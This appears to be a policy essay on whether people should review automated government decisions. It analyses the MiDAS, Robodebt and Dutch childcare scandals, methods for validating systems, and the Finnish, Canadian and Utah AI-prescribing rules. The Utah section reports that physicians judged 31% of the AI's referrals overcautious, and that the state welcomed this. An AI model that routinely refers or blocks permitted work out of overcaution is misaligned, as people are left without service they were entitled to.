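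Huq correctly replies that officials generalise too, but an official can hear something that nobody planned for, such as a month of unusual overtime, and conclude that the generalisation doesn't apply. That flexibility is valuable only when the law lets officials use it, and it brings back the variation between strict and lenient officials.

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. A judge could in principle be put on trial one day, which expresses the equality of citizens and gives the judge a reason to take the defendant's position seriously. Software can never be put on trial, however accurate it becomes. Critics can object that a financially secure official may be as unlikely to claim housing support as the software is, and that the lawmakers and managers who choose the software's rules could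 be subject to them. Better error rates can't refute an argument about who has the standing to judge, but they can show how many more mistakes following it would cause. At the example agency, having officials decide every claim unaided would mean 3,000 more mistakes a year, which seems a lot to accept so that claimants are judged by people who could be in their place.

Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi, who write on privacy law, object to treating automation as the cure for human biases. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and may never be able to. An agency that automates such a decision tends to rely on what it can count, and so ends up answering a different question from the one it started with. They also accept that people often do badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their argument therefore supports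 leaving some decisions entirely to people, but gives little support to having a person sign off on the software's answer.

Cen and Raghavan propose a right that fits more easily with automation. Every rule drawn from data will be wrong for some people, through no fault of theirs, and nobody can identify all of them in advance. A decision-maker should therefore not presume that the rule suits a particular person. Before imposing a serious harm, they should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more certain they should be. A jailed defendant could invoke the right by showing that the judge relied on a prediction too uncertain to justify jailing him, without having to prove that the decision was mistaken.

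They ask decision-makers to consider individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation means using all the relevant information about the person. Some uncertainty remains even then, and more data can reduce only part of it, because some of the future is unknowable when the decision is made. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the harm the decision could do. In an extreme example, they imagine a rule that confines newborns for life if they are predicted to commit murder. Such a rule would be unjustified even if it used every fact available at birth.

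Honoring the right can increase the total number of mistakes. If the example agency denied claims only when the software was at least 95% sure that the claimant was ineligible, it would still deny the 25,000 people with a 4% chance of being eligible, but it would grant the 5,000 with a 40% chance. Wrongful denials would fall from 3,000 to 1,000, while wrongful grants would rise from 2,000 to 5,000, so total mistakes would rise from 5,000 to 6,000. An agency that thinks a wrongful denial is much worse than a wrongful grant should accept the extra mistakes. It wouldn't need an official to make these decisions, since Cen and Raghavan apply their standard to machines as well as to people.

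Coglianese is among the leading advocates of automated government, but in other work he worries that it could be accurate and fair and still lack empathy. He doesn't think a right to a human decision would solve this, because officials can be cold and erratic. A 2011 study found that among the 15 most active judges in one American social security office, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Coglianese suggests that courts should consider a right to human empathy instead. Under such a right, an agency could let software decide but would have to give people a chance to talk to someone who listens and acknowledges their situation.

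### Three cases

In the first example, a tax office's software withholds a refund because an employer has reported a higher salary than the taxpayer declared. The law fixes what counts as income, so the decision involves no leniency or judgment of character. Individual justice adds very little here, since officials shouldn't tax people according to a personal view of their merits. If the employer's report is wrong, the taxpayer has to be able to submit pay slips and have the refund recalculated, and software could handle both steps. Some taxpayers will need a person to explain the problem and take down their side of the story, but that person doesn't need to make the decision.

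That changes if the tax office accuses the taxpayer of lying. The office is then assigning blame for a past act, and it needs evidence of what this taxpayer knew and intended. As with Smith's laptop, a profile isn't enough. There is also a good argument that a person should make the accusation and answer for it, because blame is a moral judgement.

Parole hearings are the best case for a human decision-maker. Huq treats parole as a prediction, and he thinks evidence about other prisoners can be good enough to make it. If the law makes release depend only on the risk of another crime, and a tested tool predicts that better than the board does, relying on the board's hunches keeps some prisoners locked up unnecessarily and puts some future victims in danger. But a board may also have to consider whether the prisoner has shown remorse or has served enough time. Huq excludes decisions with an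 ethical component from automation, so by his own standard the software could estimate the risk but not decide whether to release the prisoner.

Role reversal also matters most to the prisoner here, because the state is deciding whether to keep them locked up. Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, which is by definition discretionary. Defenders can answer that a prisoner may have no right to receive mercy and still have a right to ask someone capable of granting it. A listener who passes the prisoner's words to a machine wouldn't satisfy that right. The practical difficulty is that a board free to refuse release on moral grounds can reintroduce its hunches about risk as moral objections, so the law would have to require it to record its moral reasons separately.

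The third case is a disability claim based on an unusual illness, which may be rare in the software's training data. Cen and Raghavan explain that if a condition appears only once in that data, a model that minimises its average error can do badly on patients who have it. Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision may not protect them. Suppose that 100 of the 25,000 people to whom the software gives a 4% chance have the illness, and that 60 of them are eligible. If 940 of the other 24,900 are also eligible, the group contains 1,000 eligible people and the 4% estimate is calibrated. Yet the software would wrongly deny all 60 eligible people with the illness, and the agency would see nothing wrong in the overall figures.

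This claimant needs a decision-maker who can consider evidence that the software was not built to use, such as a specialist's letter describing how the illness affects her work. Today that will usually be a person, preferably one with medical knowledge, but the reason is accuracy and would no longer apply if a machine became better at the task. A general examiner may never have heard of the illness either, and the physicians who diagnosed rare orthopaedic diseases did much better after they saw a language model's suggestions. She also needs someone to hear her, because a form designed for common conditions may have no place for what she most needs to explain. That person must be able to add her account to the file and have the claim decided again. Someone who could only sympathise would give her the kind of false assurance that Green attributes to review.

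## What happened when automated decisions ran without effective review

Defenders of human review usually argue from scandals, and they often cite three: the MiDAS fraud system in Michigan, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. In each, a government demanded money from tens of thousands of people on grounds that later proved invalid. These schemes are the hardest test for the case against mandates, which rests mostly on cases where software decides better than officials, because they decided far worse.

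### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in late 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' wage reports. When they didn't match, it sent the claimant questions, usually through an online account. Many claimants had stopped checking the account because they were back at work, and those who didn't answer in time could be found to have committed fraud. Claimants' lawyers objected that the software spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so it showed income in weeks when the person had none. The penalty for fraud was up to four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment.

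According to Bridge Michigan, the state's system was designed to operate without human oversight. Officials therefore did not have to ask whether a claimant had meant to deceive anyone, even though that intent separates fraud from a mistake on a form.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and that 93% of those the state re-examined were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further check of about 28,000 cases from the same years. By May 2017 the agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The two figures cover different batches, so they don't give an error rate for the whole scheme, but both are far too high for accusations of fraud.

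Claimants had a right to appeal, but people who never saw the finding were likely to miss the deadline. Three claimants sued the agency in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, alleging that it had violated their right to due process and collected money unlawfully. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that in most circumstances people can sue the state for money when its officers violate their rights under the Michigan constitution, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. The state settled that autumn for $20 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, so an equal share would have been $500, about seven years after the accusation.

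### Robodebt

Robodebt was based entirely on spreading earnings evenly, which was one of several complaints in Michigan. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry, explains that Australia's Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11. It ran from 2015 until November 2019.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only a total for a longer period, usually a year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. If that produced a debt, the person had to disprove it, often with pay slips several years old.

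Suppose the example agency pays a jobless claimant $500 a fortnight and deducts 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and correctly claims $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which cuts her entitlement to $50. The agency bills her for 13 × $450, or $5,850, though she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for anyone without standard full-time hours. It works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

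The department had matched tax and benefit records for years, and staff had investigated the mismatches. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes Robodebt as little more than that process with the human investigation removed. Staff had raised about 20,000 debts a year, and the software raised 20,000 a week. The total came to 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice* gave an earlier count of about 433,000 people and estimated that the government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

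In November 2019 the Federal Court ruled in the *Amato* case that a debt the department had raised in this way was unlawful. The department had no evidence of what the person had earned in any given fortnight. The same flaw affected every debt based on averaging alone, even if the amount happened to be right.

People could appeal in theory, but the letters left out basic information such as a contact number, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities. Someone who got through had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider and then go to an internal review officer. Carney adds that the department often refused to make the formal decision needed to appeal to an outside tribunal. Only about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 cases, reached a tribunal. Nobody knows how many people gave up at the internal stage, because the department didn't label Robodebt cases.

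About 210 tribunal rulings went against the scheme, and the department appealed none of them. The rulings were private and settled one case each, while an appeal would have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone. The Royal Commission concluded that the department avoided appealing for that reason. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 tribunal decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. Carney sat on the tribunal and ruled against the scheme in 2017, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the inquiry backed his account on this point.

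Compensation has come in two rounds. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the 2021 settlement covered interest and legal costs and included the government's agreement not to pursue invalid debts. After an appeal, the court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each, and that the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, mostly in repaid or cancelled debt. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

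### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is the most useful of these for a dispute about human review, because officials did handle the flagged cases. The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications by risk and passed those with the highest scores to officials for checking. One input was whether the applicant was Dutch. A 2021 Amnesty International investigation found that officials saw the high score but not the reasons for it.

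Officials' own decisions caused much of the harm. They asked parents for detailed records and treated gaps as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance. For example, a parent who could prove paying only €1,800 of her €2,000 share of childcare costs could have to repay the full €10,000 the state had contributed. Officials also stopped payments to groups of parents because the parents used the same childminding agency, without establishing what each of them had done.

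The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed lawmakers and judges as well as officials, and the government resigned the following month. Many parents had appealed, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years, until October 2019.

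The Dutch case has no audited error rate comparable to Michigan's. According to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, more than 69,000 people had applied for compensation, and the recovery agency had assessed all of them by the end of 2025. Recognised victims get at least €30,000. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, the government put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total paid at more than €1.7 billion. Those figures imply roughly 42,000 victims, or about six in ten applicants. This share covers only people who applied to a deliberately generous scheme, so it is weak evidence of how often officials were wrong in general.

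About 60% of recognised parents received the €30,000 minimum, and the other 40% received about €56,000 on average. The Dutch government still aims to finish compensating parents financially by the end of 2027, but new claims for additional damages keep arriving, with 286 between April and June 2026 according to government figures.

### Which safeguard would have stopped each scheme

| Safeguard | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
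|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | Probably, if officials needed evidence of intent | Only if officials had to obtain pay slips | No, officials already checked flagged cases |
| Legal and statistical testing before launch | Yes | Yes, if officials could not hide the result | Yes for the use of nationality, but the repayment rule needed a separate legal test |
| Workable appeal | For people who saw the notice | Only if a ruling bound the department in every case | No, the courts upheld the repayment rule until 2019 |
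| Sample audit | Yes | Yes, if auditors compared debts with pay slips | Only if auditors questioned the repayment rule |

Routine review would have done the most good in Michigan. Where 93% of fraud findings are wrong, review reduces errors if *d*/*f* exceeds only 0.075, so even a reviewer who tossed a coin would help. Out of 1,000 findings, the coin would cancel 465 of the 930 wrong ones and 35 of the 70 right ones, reducing total errors from 930 to 500. For the batch with 47.5% reversals, the threshold is about 1.1, which any official who read the file with moderate care should beat. An accusation of fraud also needs some evidence of intent, and an official who had to write that evidence down would often have found none.

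An official's signature would have helped much less in Robodebt. An official who checked the software's division of yearly income would have found it correct and approved the debt. At 20 minutes each, 44 full-time staff could have approved all 794,000 debts in four years. Officials who had to obtain pay slips would have found the real earnings, but they would have worked much more slowly. At the old rate of 20,000 debts a year, the department would have needed about 40 years to raise as many debts as the software did. Review could therefore have limited Robodebt if it had required officials to collect evidence, not just check the software's answer.

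Even outsiders who reheard a case from the beginning often missed the legal flaw. The tribunal accepted averaging in 114 of its roughly 324 rulings on the question, or about 35%. Its members had far more authority and independence than a benefits official does. Some of the 114 cases may have had better evidence than others, but it's hard to believe that junior staff would have been better at spotting an unlawful rule.

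A legal check before launch would have dealt with the rule once, rather than in each of 794,000 cases. Statistical testing would have helped too, because Carney notes that the government already held data contradicting the assumption that claimants had steady incomes. But officials must not be able to hide the results of the legal check. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, on "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The inquiry's report (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) recommends that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on the question with the proposals.

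Testing the Dutch model would have covered only part of the problem. Anyone could have seen nationality on the list of inputs, and comparing scores for Dutch and foreign applicants would have shown its effect. But even a perfectly fair model would have sent parents to officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule, for which lawmakers, officials and judges shared responsibility.

The appeals record weakens the critics' case for replacing routine review with appeals. The Australian tribunal was free and informal, and about two-thirds of its rulings on averaging went against the government, but the scheme continued. Carney concludes that reviews requested by individuals cannot adequately check software that issues thousands of decisions a week. In the Netherlands, more appeals would have produced more judgments confirming the repayment rule.

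An audit would have exposed MiDAS's errors quickly, since about 19 of 20 findings randomly sampled from the first batch would have been wrong. Auditors in the other two countries would have needed to check more than whether each decision followed the rule, since nearly every decision could have passed that test.

### What defenders and critics conclude

Defenders of human review conclude that governments should never have let software accuse or bill people without an official deciding. A lawyer quoted by IDM said the lesson of the Robodebt report was that there should have been a human in the loop. The Royal Commission gives this view some support. Carney quotes the Commission's view that human discretion is "a vital component" of social security and that a human should preferably make the final decision in some cases. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*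 notes that the Commission wanted "human agency" at the centre of such systems. The Australian Government promised in its response to put humans "back at the centre of human services".

The promise has since led to something close to a requirement for human review. The department responsible for jobseekers paused automated cancellations of their payments after realising that the software didn't follow the law. In December 2025 it committed to once again having public servants take part in every decision to sanction people.

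Critics answer that people caused these disasters. The Australian Academy of the Humanities attributes Robodebt's errors to a series of human decisions. Officials chose to average incomes, concealed the legal doubts and ignored the tribunal. None of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations requires a person to approve each automated decision. For automated systems, the Commission recommends a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, published business rules and a body with power to monitor and audit. These measures are close to what the critics propose in place of mandatory human review.

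A more careful defence treats the mandate as insurance, because an agency can't be certain in advance whether it has bought good software or another MiDAS. At the example agency, where the software gets 5% of claims wrong, a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 2% of correct decisions adds a net 400 errors a year. If the software got 30% of claims wrong, the same reviewer would remove 9,000 errors and add 1,400, leaving 7,600 fewer. Review therefore reduces expected errors if the chance of such bad software is above 5%, because 400/(400 + 7,600) is 0.05. After these scandals, many people would put the chance higher than that for a newly built benefits system.

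But the calculation assumes that reviewers would still catch 30% of the errors. If the fault is a rule that looks correct in every file, they might override only 2% of its wrong decisions, the same rate as for its right ones. They would then remove 600 errors and add 1,400, so review would increase the number of errors whether the software was good or bad. Review protects against faults that an official can see in a single case.

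On that test, the MiDAS case supports the defenders of human review. Officials could have seen when a file contained no evidence of fraud, and the work would have been modest. At 20 minutes a case, checking all 53,633 would have taken about 12 staff-years. Review would also have protected people from penalties and seized wages while an audit was under way, though critics can fairly say that the audit itself would have taken less work.

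Robodebt's central flaw was an unlawful rule, which supports the critics of mandatory human review. Such a rule needs lawyers to check it before launch and someone with the power to stop it afterwards. The case supports the defenders more narrowly, because when the department withdrew the staff who investigated mismatches, it lost their access to evidence and the limit they placed on how many people it could bill. None of the safeguards the critics propose was working in their place.

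Of these cases, the Dutch scandal is the strongest evidence against the view that a human check is enough. The tax office used selective review, in which a rule sends only some cases to a person, and sending a case to an official exposed the parents to harm. Better reviewers might have been lenient about small gaps in the paperwork, but the courts were telling them they didn't have to be. Critics of required review can't cite the scandal as evidence for appeals either, and lawmakers would have had to change the repayment rule however the office chose its cases.

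## Validation and public justification before a system is adopted

MiDAS and Robodebt were flawed from their first decisions, so someone could have found the flaws earlier. Many critics of review mandates therefore want governments to focus on choosing systems well. Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, is the most fully developed. An agency would have to justify a system in writing and get the justification approved by the public, or by a body answerable to the public, before using the system.

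### Green's two stages

The agency first shows that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, are unacceptable however accurate the tool is, and he calls these "red lines." If no red line applies, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task it will be used for, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The agency must also have a reasonably good measure of the outcome it cares about, and it needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

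Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a grid:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |

For decisions the grid assigns to "mainly or only people", the agency may use the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it improves people's decisions. The example agency's income check belongs in the top left, because the law sets the limit and the software compares two figures. Green accepts that too much human involvement in such a decision could make it worse. An accusation that a claimant lied belongs in the right-hand column.

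An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm would then have to show that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would oversee the algorithm. He would also require a plan for monitoring the staff after launch, such as by checking whether their overrides differ by race. None of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test people and algorithm together before adoption.

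The result of such a test depends on what the reviewers' results are compared with. Reviewers who raise the example agency's errors from 5,000 to 5,400 would still pass if they were compared only with officials working without the software, who make 8,000 errors. The agency's report therefore has to compare officials alone, software alone and the two together.

Once the report is public, someone has to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments that want to use surveillance technology to report on its uses, impacts and governance to the City Council. The Council discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often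 review whether the agency has done this.

A council vote gives the public much more power than notice and comment does. A council can refuse a system, but under notice and comment the agency that wants the system makes the final decision, and objectors have to persuade a judge that it ignored them. Green wants approval by the public or an accountable body, and only the council vote clearly provides that.

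His standard gives several grounds for refusal. The use may cross a red line, the decision may need discretion that the algorithm can't exercise, or the agency may have hidden the algorithm or failed to test it. The agency may also lack evidence that its reviewers would catch errors, because he treats human oversight as ineffective until the agency proves otherwise.

### How an agency could test its software

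Green sets no pass mark, because he thinks the meaning of "improve" depends on the decision. The agency has to set its own, and should do so before it sees any results, since managers who choose the measure afterwards can pick one that the software happens to pass. The example agency might require its software to make fewer mistakes than its officials, by a margin too large to attribute to chance, without wrongly denying a larger share of eligible people than they do.

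An agency should compare software with its officials' current performance, not with a perfect decision-maker. Software that gets 5,000 claims wrong looks like progress if officials get 8,000 wrong, but the agency should reject it if they get only 3,000 wrong.

To count mistakes, the agency has to know the right answers. It could draw closed claims at random, remove the original decisions and give each file to three experienced officials. They would decide separately and could ask claimants for missing pay slips. The majority's answer would count as correct. This review would also cover eligible people who accepted a refusal and never came back, but appear in the agency's records as correctly denied.

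Comparing the software with past decisions, instead of using the panel, penalises the software for every official mistake it avoids. If the software and the officials make their mistakes independently, only the official is wrong on 7.6% of claims and only the software is wrong on 4.6%. Judged by past decisions, the software would therefore appear to be wrong on 12.2% of claims and the officials on none.

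Suppose the panel checks the officials' decisions on 2,000 claims and finds 160 mistakes, or 8%. It checks the software's decisions on another 2,000 and finds 100, or 5%. The gap is 3 percentage points. Chance affects both samples, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/2,000) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 points either way. The true gap is therefore probably between 1.5 and 4.5 points, and the software passes. With samples of 500 the margin would have been 3 points, and the agency could not have ruled out that the two were equally good. To prove a gap of one point, 6% against 5%, it would need about 4,000 claims in each sample.

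A system can pass validation overall and still fail for a small group. If one claimant in 20 is self-employed, a sample of 2,000 contains about 100 of them, and a 5% error rate in that group has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points. To measure the rate more precisely, the agency would have to add extra self-employed claims to the sample.

Old files can't show how the software handles current claims, so the agency next runs it silently on live ones. Officials decide the same claims as usual, and nobody sees the software's answers, so they can't sway the officials. The silent run will also reveal problems such as a late payroll feed before they cost anyone money.

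A silent run takes little work to score, because the panel can skip the claims on which the software and the official agree. On those claims both are right or both are wrong, so they don't show which is better. In 10,000 claims, about five weeks' intake, the two would disagree on 1,220. The panel would side with the software on 760 and with the officials on 460. The difference of 300 claims is the same 3-point gap, now with a margin of error of only 0.7 points. The panel should still read some of the claims on which they agree, because an unlawful rule that both follow would never cause a disagreement. Even then the panel might miss the rule, as the Australian tribunal often did, so lawyers have to check the rules separately.

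Finally, the agency launches the system in stages. It could start by automating grants in one district, since a wrongful grant usually does a claimant less harm than a wrongful denial. It would move to the next stage only if errors stayed within limits written down at the start, and go back a stage if they didn't.

### A medical device with a pass mark

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The ACCESS trial later used the same software to examine young patients. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the device, led the study that led to the authorisation. The researchers set two main targets in advance. The device had to flag at least 85% of patients who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of those who did not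 (its specificity). They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and a specialist reading centre provided the correct diagnoses using more detailed images than the device received.

The device flagged 87.2% of the patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from about 82% to 91%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was above 85%. But the targets and results were public. The targets were absolute figures rather than a comparison with doctors, which is a gap in the method. In a clinic where four in five patients never go to their specialist appointment, most patients would otherwise get no examination.

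### Finland and Canada

Finland has put rules for adopting automated decisions into its general administrative law. Parliament approved the reform on 23 February 2023, according to *Automated decision-making* by Varma, a Finnish pension insurer. It took effect on 1 May, and authorities had 18 months to bring existing processes into line. Authorities may automate a decision only if it needs no individual consideration, a test close to Green's question about discretion. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, described the bill as limited to "rule-based" and fully automated decisions, with duties covering development, introduction and monitoring. At Traficom, the transport and communications agency, an official takes over any case that needs further investigation, and the automated decisions use no learning AI.

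The authority must also justify each use. According to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, the Centre makes a separate decision for each matter it automates, giving the grounds and the laws that apply. The PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, publishes its deployment decisions. These rules also cover unemployment benefits, for which Job Market Finland describes provisions on who bears official responsibility. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions.

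The designers of Robodebt would have struggled to name the law that allowed averaging. But in Finland the authority that wants the system also makes the deployment decision, and officials as determined as Australia's could have named the wrong law. The rules also leave out mixed arrangements. When the PRH's system drafts a decision and an officer finalises it, that does not count as automated decision-making under the Act. An authority can therefore escape the duties by having someone sign, much as Green found with laws against "solely" automated decisions. The performance of mixed arrangements is the hardest to predict, so they need at least as much testing as fully automated systems.

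Canada's version is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that a federal department completes and publishes before it puts a system into use. The answers produce a risk score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry stricter duties, including the final human decision described earlier, and a system at the top level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Reporting enough safeguards lowers the score by 15%. A system at 55% of the maximum would then fall below the 50% line between the second and third levels, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

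The tool helps decide how much scrutiny a system deserves, but it does not replace testing the system. The score depends on the kind of decision and the safeguards around it, so software that gets 30% of claims wrong could score the same as software that gets 5% wrong. Green counts Canada among the governments that already require assessments in advance, but when he wrote, he found none that made adoption depend on the public's approval.

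### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether it can take doctors out of prescription renewals in stages. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic start renewing prescriptions with AI. The program covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

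A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription. After the patient answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent tests, the system either approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or handle controlled drugs.

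The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. Physicians check every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients they check every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no level that these measures must reach before the next phase begins.

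TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the first five months of the pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought the referral was overcautious in 31% of them. The state's AI office called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome". The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

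Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of all cases, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the score. The 97% figure implies that the second physician sided with the system in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed.

In October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that one of the companies, Nolla Health, whose AI will prescribe acne treatments, must reach 95% agreement with physicians to move to the next phase. The AI must also never miss a case that the rules require it to stop or hand to a physician. Whether Doctronic would meet the 95% standard depends on the measure used, since it would fail with 91% and pass with 97%.

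Both of Doctronic's figures come from its own physicians, who judged the AI's recommendation on the information the AI had gathered. A silent run, with doctors deciding first, would be a stricter test. The state has started an independent review. Nobody can tell whether 91% is good without knowing how often two ordinary doctors would agree about a renewal, which neither figure measures. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise considers whether the system needs patients' full health records by looking at the information doctors usually have when they renew. Ordinary practice is the right comparison, but the state would have to measure it by sending ordinary doctors' renewals and the AI's to a panel that doesn't know which is which.

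The numbers are also too small to show whether the system is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months in, says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also says that outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. If a check of 250 patients finds no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250). After 1,250 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. Utah would therefore learn a great deal from the second phase, but it would do so while patients were already taking medicine no doctor had approved in advance.

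Utah did not seek the kind of public approval Green describes. The Utah Medical Board (2026) complained in April that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and argued that every refill requires clinical judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. But the pilot is meant to find out whether that review can stop, so this answer would no longer apply after the first phase.

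The state has since set up a working group with the board and a network of outside evaluators. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that they will assess each product's expected benefit, how it might fail and what evidence would change the decision on it. The state still decides which companies enter. Together with Nolla's pass mark, this brings the new pilots much closer to Green's first stage than Doctronic's pilot was, but they still lack his second stage, approval by the public.

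### Objections and replies

A system that passes a test can perform differently later, because the population, the system or its oversight can change. The eye device cleared about nine in ten healthy adults in its own trial, but only about four in five healthy young people in ACCESS. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor alters an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Oversight can also loosen. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement provides for a check of every case, and the director of Utah's AI office can amend the plan in writing. It would be sensible to approve one version of a system for one population, require a new test when either changes, and monitor the system after launch. Agencies should also be careful how they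 advertise a pass, because a high published accuracy may make reviewers doubt their own judgment, as it seems to have done in the heart-sound trial.

Another objection is that a panel drawn from an agency's own staff will repeat the agency's habits. Random errors by the panel do little harm: if it got 2% of claims wrong at random, the measured gap between officials and software would shrink from 3 points to about 2.9. Shared habits are worse, because if the whole office ignores overtime, the panel will mark software wrong every time it counts overtime properly. The agency could add people from outside, such as a tribunal member or an adviser who represents claimants. A panel works for eligibility decisions, because the file and a few pay slips settle most questions. It cannot know whether a jailed defendant would have fled, so testing predictions requires evidence about outcomes, which is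 much harder to get.

Agencies and vendors have an incentive to write favourable assessments. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's two chief executives co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Under Green's standard, the study could not have justified the pilot. Publishing a fixed pass mark in advance makes such evidence easier to reject, and outside evaluators help if they can draw their own sample of cases. Neither measure would stop officials from hiding legal advice, as they did in Robodebt.

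Requiring approval delays the benefits of good software. The example agency's software would prevent 3,000 mistakes a year, so a six-month approval process would let 1,500 of them happen. But suppose the agency might instead have bought software that gets 30% of claims wrong, making 22,000 more mistakes a year than its officials do, and that this software would run for a year before anyone stopped it. If the approval process always caught such software, it would prevent more mistakes than it allowed when the chance of buying the bad software was above about 6%, because 1,500/(22,000 + 1,500) is 0.064. If the bad software ran for four years, as Robodebt did, that threshold would fall below 2%.

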